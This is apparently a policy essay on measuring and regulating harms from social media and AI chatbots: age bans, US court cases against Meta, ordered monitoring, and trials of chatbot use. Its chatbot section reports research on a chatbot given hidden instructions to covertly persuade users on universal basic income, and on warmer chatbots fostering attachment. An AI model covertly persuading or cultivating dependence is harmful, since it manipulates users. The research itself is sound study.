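Another analysis, reported in *Age-verification flaws undermine Australia's social media ban for under-16s* (Carey, 2026), found little evidence that the restrictions were working. Social media companies urged caution about the early data while the government considered tougher powers and penalties, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*. The companies have an interest in avoiding penalties, but a few months is a short time to judge such a large change. Courts were due to hear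 legal challenges to the age limit in November 2026.

### Why the health results may be hard to read

The evaluation is unlikely to show whether the limit improves children's mental health if compliance stays this low. Suppose losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, the average benefit that adults got from leaving Facebook. If 10.3 per cent of children lose their accounts, the average improvement across all children is:

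0.103 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005 standard deviations

Detecting an effect that small would take about 590,000 answers per group. The benefit could be larger if friends leave together, but it would have to be many times larger for a study of this size to detect it. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from a null result whether the age limit doesn't help children or platforms have barely enforced it.

Stricter enforcement would make a health effect easier to detect, but it would also change the policy halfway through the study, so the researchers would need a record of when each platform introduced new checks. If platforms tightened their checks at different times, the researchers could compare children who mainly used one platform with children who mainly used another. Australia could have learned more by introducing the limit in randomly chosen regions first, although parents elsewhere might have objected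 to waiting and platforms can't always determine where a child lives.

### Age limits and safer design

Politicians in at least a dozen EU countries want a higher minimum age too. Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt explain that the DSA restricts how countries can raise it, because the act is meant to set the same rules for platforms across the EU. The Commission holds that a country may choose a minimum age but may not impose extra duties on platforms. A higher limit would also need better enforcement than the present limit gets. In April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not effectively kept children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook, as Digital Watch's *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access* reports.

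The three authors also object that bans reduce companies' incentive to make their products better for everyone. An age limit does not help a 16-year-old woken by notifications at 2 am. But a regulator needs years of investigation and litigation to make a company change a design, while a parliament can pass an age limit in weeks. The choice between the two depends partly on how much harm will happen in the meantime, which neither approach currently measures well.

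Australia's parliament has been considering a bill that would give platforms a "digital duty of care", with compulsory risk assessments and tools that give users more control. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on the bill in November in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). The duty would bring Australia closer to the European approach. Europe's experience suggests that, unless the law or the regulator specifies which outcomes a risk assessment must report, companies will probably list their safeguards without reporting whether they work.

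## United States courts, speech law and ordered monitoring

The United States has no federal law like the Digital Services Act. *After Liability* (Shahi, Shelby and Monsivais, 2026) says that no single agency has the authority or technical expertise to govern platform design. States have passed their own laws, but federal judges have blocked several of them under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Lawsuits have achieved more. In 2026 a jury and a judge held Meta responsible for harm from the design of its products, and a settlement with the states provides for an independent auditor with access to Meta's internal data.

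### How speech law limits platform laws

When a company challenges a law that affects speech, the result depends heavily on how strictly judges review the law. If the law singles out speech for its content, it usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. Judges are more lenient with laws that apply regardless of content, such as limits on noise, and with rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell.

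California lost two cases over compelled reports in 2024. Its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to assess whether a new service might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce that risk. In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept that requirement on hold. It reasoned that the state was making companies give opinions on what might harm children and using them as censors. The next month, it ruled for X in a challenge to a law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges treated those reports as compelled opinions rather than statements of fact because people disagree about the definitions.

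Limits on feeds raise a different question, whether ranking posts is itself speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on moderation, the Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But it left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A feed tuned purely for engagement might fit that description.

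The Ninth Circuit took up that question in September 2025, in a trade association's challenge to California's limits on "addictive feeds" for minors. The judges refused to block the main limits, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each algorithm works. They blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because they found that it singled out a particular kind of content.

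New Mexico's First Judicial District Court reached almost the opposite conclusion in August 2026. It refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, partly because these determine how people see other users' posts. It ordered Meta to hide like counts from minors by default because it thought the counts did not alter the posts themselves. Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind New Mexico's courts, but Meta can cite them on appeal. So it is still unclear which design features a government may regulate.

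Section 230, a 1996 federal law, also generally protects companies from liability for what users post. In 2024, another federal appeals court ruled in a case about a ten-year-old who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover it. A company that calls its feed its own speech may therefore gain protection under the First Amendment but lose it under Section 230.

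### Whether rules on aggregate effects avoid the problem

Lubin and Gilbert reply that their scheme would not judge anyone's speech, because a regulator would look at a product's combined effect on a group, not at whether a particular post was acceptable. A company could carry any lawful video, provided that its product did not make the group's health measurably worse.

This reply works best for the duty to measure. Suppose a law required a company to add a standard question about sleep to its A/B tests and publish the averages. The company would be reporting a number, not an opinion on what counts as extremism or what might harm a child. That resembles the factual disclosures that the Supreme Court has let governments require in advertising since 1985. But the court was dealing with advertisements and required the facts to be uncontroversial, and a company might argue that publishing a depression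 score implies a disputed claim about its product. A fixed questionnaire is still much safer legally than an open-ended risk assessment.

The reply is weaker for limits on a feed. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulating it. If a new ranking lowers girls' mood because of what the videos show, a limit triggered by their mood depends on their reaction to speech, even if no official watches the videos. If teenagers lose sleep because their phones buzz at 2 am, the harm has little to do with what the notifications say. Rules about sleep are therefore easier to defend than rules about mood. Rules about trust in institutions are probably the hardest to defend, because a feed full of justified criticism could violate them.

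Measurement could still make later limits easier to defend. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had relied mostly on correlational studies, and the court wanted evidence that the games caused harm. It also noted that the measured effects were small and similar to those of other media such as cartoons. A randomised test would supply the causal evidence that California lacked. But a very large test can detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and judges might not consider so small an effect a compelling reason to restrict speech.

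### Federal bills and a Minnesota law

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act is the main federal proposal on researchers' access to platform data. Senators from both parties introduced it in December 2022 and again in June 2023, but neither version reached a floor vote. The bill would require large platforms to provide data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Like Article 40 of the DSA, it deals mainly with data that companies already have, so it would not make them measure anything new.

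Two other bills concern children's safety. As Shahi and colleagues describe them, the Kids Online Safety Act would create a general duty to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use, while the KIDS Act would require only "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures". The researchers worry that a company could satisfy the KIDS Act with paperwork. Critics of the Kids Online Safety Act say it would threaten young people's privacy and cut vulnerable groups off from information they need.

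Minnesota passed a law in 2024, with a start date of July 2025, that requires platforms to publish descriptions of product experiments on 1,000 or more users. They must report how each version affected people's exposure to content that users considered poor or unwanted, or that broke the platform's rules. This comes closer to accountability infrastructure than any of the federal bills because it makes platforms disclose the results of A/B tests, but it doesn't require them to run tests or to measure sleep or depression. Platforms could also challenge it with the argument X used in California, though a measured difference between two groups is more factual than a definition of hate speech.

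### The cases of 2026

Private plaintiffs and state officials have meanwhile sued platforms over negligence, deception and public nuisance. Four cases produced the main results:

| Case | Finding on causation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube (Los Angeles) | Jury found that platform design contributed to one user's harm | $6 million in damages |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Judge found that Meta's platforms substantially contributed to a youth mental health crisis | $375 million in penalties, a $567 million fund and design changes |
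| Breathitt County School District v. four companies | None, because the companies settled before trial | Reported total of $27 million |
| 29 states v. Meta (federal court) | None, because Meta settled during trial | At least $12.1 billion, design changes and an auditor |

The Los Angeles plaintiff, K.G.M., began using YouTube and Instagram as a minor. She linked her compulsive use to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, and sued in 2023 over infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. Her lawyers challenged the apps' design rather than any post, which helped them avoid Section 230. The jury found in her favor on 25 March 2026. Jurors did not find Mark Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Both companies said they would appeal.

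Meta's share of the damages was $4.2 million, which it earns in about 11 minutes. Thousands of similar claims are pending, so the precedent matters more than the sum. But Shahi and colleagues point out that the verdict did not specify which features must change or how much risk is acceptable. A jury doesn't have to decide either question to award damages to one person.

The school districts have not yet tested their claims at trial. Breathitt County, a small rural district in Kentucky, was to be the first of about 1,200 to do so (Fortune, 2026), but YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled, and Meta followed about a week later (Daily Journal). *Schools' $27M Social Media Settlement* puts the total at $27 million. *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026) criticises the district's agreement with Google for entrenching Google's products in the schools and releasing the company from responsibility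 for possible future harms. The school district in Tucson, Arizona, is due to go to trial in early 2027.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico tried its case against Meta in two parts. In March 2026 a jury considered whether Meta had misled the public. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many under-18s would not have used the platform if they had been properly informed of the risks. They estimated 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The verdict was therefore mainly about deception, and did not require jurors to find that Instagram had made those children ill. Penalties for deception can be very large without proof of an effect on health. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate New Mexico case about data privacy.

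Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second part, on public nuisance, without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as clean air. Meta had compared its platforms to a polluting factory to argue that a court may stop the emissions but not close the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against the company, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. Lubin and Gilbert had made a similar comparison in 2022.

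On causation, the judge relied partly on Zachary Ward, a health scientist. Ward used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils, adjusted for other factors the survey recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He attributed 26 per cent of cases of depressive symptoms, 20 per cent of anxiety symptoms and 15 per cent of sleep deprivation to social media.

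These estimates are large, and they cover all social media, not just Meta's platforms. Suppose 30 per cent of teenagers have symptoms of depression. Removing 26 per cent of those cases would leave about 22 per cent of teenagers with symptoms. If symptoms follow a bell curve, that is an average improvement of roughly 0.24 standard deviations, compared with about 0.05 for adults who left Facebook. Years of exposure to several platforms might well affect teenagers more than a few weeks without Facebook affects adults. But depression may also have led pupils to use social media more, and adjusting for family background or bullying does not rule that out.

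Meta's experts testified that research has not definitively established that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought they had defined the relevant evidence too narrowly. He preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including internal documents and the testimony of teachers and doctors. He added that even without Ward's percentages, it was highly probable that features encouraging use at all hours would increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep.

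### Legal and scientific causation

A court and a scientific journal could reach different conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake. In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. In the earlier example of a harm margin, a measured worsening of 0.012 was not statistically significant, but it implied a 96 per cent chance of at least some harm. A scientist would normally report that result as inconclusive, but a judge could find that the product had probably done harm and then ask whether the harm was substantial.

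A legal cause also doesn't have to be the main one. New Mexico's standard jury instruction defines a cause as something that contributes to an injury, even in combination with other causes, if it is a significant link. Biedscheid accepted that poverty, violence and rival apps also harm the state's teenagers. He still held Meta responsible, by analogy with the rule that someone who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for all the damage. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, highlights this part of the decision. Under this reasoning, a court can find a company liable without deciding how much of a national trend the company caused.

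Courts sometimes have to decide questions that scientists cannot answer. An experiment on 100,000 teenagers could establish an average effect on depression, but not whether K.G.M. would have become depressed without Instagram. The Los Angeles jury had to decide that from her history and expert testimony. Its verdict settles her dispute with the companies, subject to appeal, but researchers can learn very little from it about anyone else.

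The "more likely than not" standard stays the same whatever the consequences of a wrong decision, whereas Bradford Hill advised demanding more evidence for more burdensome actions. Judges do consider those consequences when they choose a remedy. Biedscheid, for example, found that recommendations and autoplay contributed to compulsive use, but he still weighed the burden of changing them.

### What New Mexico asked for and got

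| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ban autoplay and infinite scroll | Refused |
| Change the recommendation algorithm | Refused |
| Stop push notifications to minors at night and during school | Granted, for 10 pm to 7 am and for 8 am to 3 pm on school days |
| Limit minors' use | Granted, at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
| Fund a 15-year treatment and prevention programme | Reduced to five years and $567 million |
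| Appoint a child safety monitor | Refused, with reports from Meta twice a year instead |

The night-time rule has a significant exception in that messages from people a teenager is connected to can still trigger notifications. The monthly limit of 90 hours is equivalent to three hours a day. According to internal data, the heaviest 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month. If they kept to the limit, their use would fall by more than a third, while many lighter users would notice no difference.

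Biedscheid did not order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations because such changes might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, and because restricting Meta but not its competitors could damage the company unfairly. He thought the changes needed legislation covering the whole industry. KANW (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit his office.

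According to Fortune (2026), the state wanted Meta to fund a monitor for at least five years, with the power to investigate internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish regular findings. Biedscheid objected that the state had not specified what the monitor would measure or what would count as compliance. That would leave both decisions to the monitor.

A list of metrics and a harm margin would answer much of that objection. If the state had proposed, for example, that the share of teenagers receiving unwanted sexual advances should fall by a third in two years, the monitor would have had a specific target to check. The judge did set one such target, requiring Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child abuse images by at least 5 per cent over five years. Even that is hard to verify, because calculating a detection rate requires estimating how many images Meta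 missed.

The order sets aside $420 million of the fund for treatment and $9 million for implementing, improving and evaluating the programme. It also requires Meta to keep its existing research tools open and lets university oversight boards, rather than Meta, decide which researchers and projects qualify. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal, and that the changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. An appeal will pause the five-year period if Meta posts a bond.

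### The abatement proposal

In 2025, Lubin and colleagues warned that a judge would have little time to design a remedy after finding a company liable, and they offered a template that courts could adapt. Under their proposal, monitoring would accompany direct orders, such as requiring safer default settings, and help the court find out whether those orders worked.

The company would collect the data through a universal holdout and added measures of harm. Outside experts would review the results along with each team's targets and product plans, but they would not veto products. Lubin and colleagues expect that access to the targets and results would show the experts how managers had weighed growth against safety, and that this alone would bring some accountability.

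Outside researchers would repeatedly survey users of several platforms, with extra participants from high-risk groups. They would ask many of the same questions as the company, so that a mismatch could reveal a problem with the internal data. They would also seek public access to samples of popular posts. This external work could continue if the company obstructed the internal work, and other courts could use the results in later cases.

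The court, or an overseer such as a state attorney general, would appoint the researchers and authorize them to inspect the company's evidence. The researchers would report on a schedule that matched the company's engineering cycle, and could alert the judge sooner if the company blocked their work. The company would pay for the work through the settlement or judgment, but would not choose the researchers. This would protect their independence better than the DSA protects that of auditors in Europe, where platforms choose and pay their own.

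The proposal's main gap is that it sets no harm margin and no automatic penalty for a bad result, so the judge would have to decide each time whether the evidence justified a new order. A company could dispute each report for months. A court could avoid some of this by specifying in the original order what result would require a rollback.

There is also a conflict of interest. An attorney general had retained three of the authors, Lubin, Ward and the public health researcher S. Bryn Austin, as litigation experts, and Lubin and Ward later testified in New Mexico. Ward in particular should not run the monitoring, because he would be checking whether experiments supported his own estimates.

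### Lessons from tobacco, e-cigarettes, opioids and software

American courts have supervised industries before, with mixed results:

| Remedy | Monitoring or disclosure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco settlement, 1998 | States enforced marketing limits, and companies released internal documents | States could spend the money on anything |
| Tobacco racketeering judgment, 2006 | Companies had to publish corrective statements | Appeals delayed the first statements until 2017 |
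| Juul settlement, 2023 | Company checked that shops refused to sell to minors | Applied to only one e-cigarette company |
| Opioid distributors' settlement, 2022 | An independent clearinghouse combined shipment data | Limits also affected treatment drugs |
| Microsoft antitrust decree, 2002 | Three technical experts had access to source code and staff | Experts could not publish their findings |

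The tobacco settlement is the best evidence that a court agreement can impose restrictions that a statute cannot. Forty-six states took part, and the companies accepted marketing restrictions similar to ones that courts had struck down when states imposed them by law. Their agreement avoided a First Amendment dispute. Social media companies could likewise agree to publish their test results or limit their feeds, even where a law requiring them to do so might be struck down.

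Youth smoking fell after the settlement, but the companies also raised prices to cover their payments, so it's hard to separate the effect of the marketing rules from the effect of higher prices. States spent only a small share of the money on preventing smoking. New Mexico's judge avoided that mistake by dividing the fund into categories in advance.

The Juul settlement shows the limits of dealing with one company at a time. By 2023, young American vapers most often reported using Elf Bar, a rival brand that the settlement did not cover. Biedscheid similarly worried about pushing teenagers from Instagram to other apps.

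The opioid settlement illustrates the risk of choosing the wrong metric. It required distributors to limit suspicious orders of controlled drugs, which include buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. Critics blame the limits for making buprenorphine harder to obtain. A limit on teenagers' exposure to videos about depression could do similar harm if it hid videos that encouraged them to seek help.

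Microsoft's technical committee is the closest model for putting experts inside a technology company. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid all three. The committee found many faults that outsiders would have struggled to detect in the technical documents Microsoft had to provide to competitors. But Microsoft took so long to correct the documents that a decree meant to last five years ran for more than eight. The committee's findings were also inadmissible in enforcement proceedings, so the public and the court learned less than they could have.

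An audit can miss important problems, as happened at Facebook. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the company to get outside privacy assessments every two years. The assessment covering 2015 to 2017 found Facebook's controls effective, although the company had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained users' data. The assessors had mainly checked whether Facebook followed its own procedures.

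None of these remedies required a company to run randomised tests of its own products. The individual parts of the abatement proposal have precedents, but the combination would be new.

### The states' settlement with Meta

The federal case came closer to ordered monitoring than New Mexico's did. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try their consumer protection claims against Meta, before a judge and an advisory jury (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). Meta settled in the second week of the trial, on terms that also covered other states and territories. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if rivals adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). Other accounts put the total between $16.8 billion and about $18 billion. The highest figure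 includes a separate agreement with Texas (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

The extra money addresses the problem of regulating one company alone. According to the IAPP, Meta would pay it only if YouTube and TikTok accepted the same restrictions (a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks) and paid matching sums. Meta would then pay more, but the restrictions would stop its competitors from taking its teenage users.

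Under the settlement, Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor. Tech Policy Press reports that the auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and communications, question staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. The federal judge approved the deal after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

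This is court-approved outside monitoring, with access similar to what Lubin and colleagues wanted. But the auditor evaluates only whether Meta has made the changes it promised, whereas their researchers would test whether such changes reduced harm. An auditor could confirm that night mode works on every teenager's phone without learning whether anyone sleeps longer. No court appears to have ordered the full combination of a holdout, added measures of harm, outside surveys and researchers who report to the judge.

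The foundation could supply part of what is missing, but teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. How Meta introduces the changes will matter more. If Meta gave a random half of teenagers night mode three months early, researchers could estimate its effect on sleep before everyone had it.

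## Applying the method to AI chatbots

Lubin and Gilbert counted ChatGPT as a platform in 2023 because the effects they worried about do not depend on a feed. At the time, teachers feared pupils would hand in AI-written essays, but Lubin and Gilbert thought restrictions based on such direct effects would not work. They wanted rules to address effects on whole groups, such as artists whose work companies had used without consent or payment to train AI models.

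Chatbots fit Lubin and Gilbert's definition loosely, since most people never share their conversations. They fit the reasoning better, because companies train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, much as they tune feeds on what people click. The scale is also similar. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Its maker, OpenAI, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all in September 2026, and Alphabet said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Under Lubin and Gilbert's scale of duties, both companies would face monthly assessments.

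### What carries over and what changes

A company can run A/B tests on a chatbot just as it does on a feed. The results should be easier to interpret, because a conversation usually involves one person and a machine, so there is less interference than on a social network. But there is still some. When someone asks ChatGPT how to fix a bicycle instead of asking a neighbour, the neighbour loses a conversation too. Suppose that, without chatbots, people would each start two more conversations with others a week. A trial in which a few people gave up chatbots would show an increase of two. If everyone gave them up, other people would also start two more conversations with each person, so the increase would be four.

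Outsiders have less to examine with chatbots than with social media. Researchers can sample public posts on X, but only the company that runs a chatbot can estimate how often people talk to it about suicide. Outsiders can send test questions and compare the answers over time, which could reveal a new political slant, for example. But they can't tell from the answers how often real users ask such questions.

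Companies also replace their models often. The best-known trial used GPT-4o, which ChatGPT had stopped using as its default model within seven months of the results. A chatbot holdout should be simpler to run than a feed holdout in one respect, because a finished model does not need regular retraining on recent behaviour. But the company would need computing capacity to keep the old model running. If a harm took two years to develop, a user might have talked to several models by then, and a trial of any one of them could miss the harm.

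### Trials lasting several weeks

Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. The researchers could not attribute either change to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the time of year might explain both.

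People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This is only an association, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start of the month-long study, but someone whose life got worse during it might have used ChatGPT more as a result.

For a given amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with just over four with text. Adjusting for daily use leaves out any effect the voices had by making people talk longer. A regulator would want to know the total effect of giving a chatbot a voice, including the effect of the extra minutes. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so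 the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how strongly a chatbot was steered to befriend people. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, by adjusting its internal calculations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

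In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. People with the warmer versions still felt sadder when conversations ended, by six points on average, and became more interested in having an AI companion. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

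A company that judged these versions by a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people like the warmer ones and miss the growing attachment. Chatbots may already be getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Over four weeks, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The 95 per cent confidence interval was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out a large effect but not one exceeding a harm margin of 0.02.

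### Giving up chatbots

A Stanford-led team tested what happens when people stop using AI assistants (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). They recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants.

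Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also interacted with more people in person. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, general wellbeing or time spent working. About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so few of them were giving up a source of companionship. In the two-week group's descriptions of how their social lives had changed, 8 per cent of answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

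The trial was small for an effect of this size. Its standard error was about 0.045, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 or more. Participants also knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better. Meta raised the same objection to Project Mercury. We also have some reason to doubt participants' self-reports. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

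The two-week group was still less lonely at that point, by 0.16 standard deviations. However, 76 per cent of that group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66 per cent of the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who answered.

OpenAI could run a far more precise trial. At a 2 per cent response rate, detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would require inviting 3.9 million people, or about 0.3 per cent of its weekly users. The company could withhold a single feature, such as memory of past conversations, without taking ChatGPT away from anyone. Memory is worth testing because, in a five-day trial with 992 people, personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information (*Tailored to you*, 2026).

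### Companion apps

Results for companion apps, which are designed for friendship or romance, depend on the comparison, because an app can help more than nothing but less than a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion felt better than students without one.

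Longer-term evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, but the study did not assign use at random, so people who were becoming unhappy may have relied on their companions more. The researchers corrected for the 63 per cent who dropped out, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they left.

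### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

AI is very persuasive when people agree to discuss a subject with it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat world championship debaters and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. But most people do not use a chatbot to debate politics.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.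 The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| Treatment | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift on a proposed $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Part of the reason is that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. Four in ten members of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But even among people who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

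This is good evidence that a company could not easily change many minds just by altering a chatbot's hidden instructions. It is weaker evidence about a company that trained its model to persuade or slanted the model's sources. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

With an effect this small and a standard error of 0.018, a regulator could not quite prove under a two-sided test that there was an effect, and the company could not prove that the effect was within a harm margin of 0.02. The regulator would also have to decide what the harm was. Changing someone's mind about basic income is not harmful in itself, but doing it secretly is objectionable even if it rarely works.

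### Grading replies and measuring users

Much of what companies publish about safety concerns a model's replies. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad replies to people in distress, then updated its GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes scores for the replies, along with estimates of how many users show signs of trouble:

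| Subject | Weekly users with possible signs | Replies that met OpenAI's standards, before and after the update | Reduction in undesired replies from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The Australian Psychological Society pointed out that, with 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some people would be suicidal without it, and some turn to it for help because they already are. OpenAI would need to compare randomly chosen groups to find out whether a version of ChatGPT made such crises more common.

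The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 0.05 per cent of users are in crisis, and that software detects 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 0.07 per cent of all users, and about three in seven of those flags will be false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 0.06 per cent instead, the total would rise to 0.10 per cent even if no one's health had changed.

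The scores for replies come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced undesired replies in ordinary use by 65 to 80 per cent. Deciding which replies are undesirable takes judgement, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Grading a chatbot's replies closely resembles content review. It is essential for catching acutely harmful replies, such as one that encourages suicide, but it can't detect a harm that no single reply causes. Most participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT for practical help. A grader would find nothing wrong with a clear answer about a spreadsheet, even if hundreds of such answers had replaced conversations with coworkers.

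OpenAI also trains its model to encourage emotionally attached users to spend time with other people. Graders can check whether the model gives this advice, but OpenAI would have to follow up with users to learn whether they take it. It could have given this part of the update to a random half of adult users for a month and asked both halves how lonely they felt and how often they saw friends. But withholding the update's improvements for suicidal users would have been unethical.

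### What regulators ask for

In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor" harm to children from chatbots that act as companions. It asked about testing before and after launch, and about how the companies make money from engagement. These are close to the questions Lubin and Gilbert wanted regulators to ask. However, the FTC issued the orders for a general study rather than for enforcement, and it asked companies only to describe their existing measurements.

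In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, over safety incidents and possible harm to consumers, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An inquiry into incidents is better suited to finding particular failures than gradual effects on a population.

States have gone further. Twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Three of the laws were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Their common themes are telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to people in crisis, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

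The requirements vary by state. California requires companies to recommend a break every three hours to users they know are minors, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The state's newer Adam's Law makes companies either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Oregon and Washington limit the techniques chatbots can use to keep people engaged (FPF, *The Rest of the West*). In October 2026, New York banned 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

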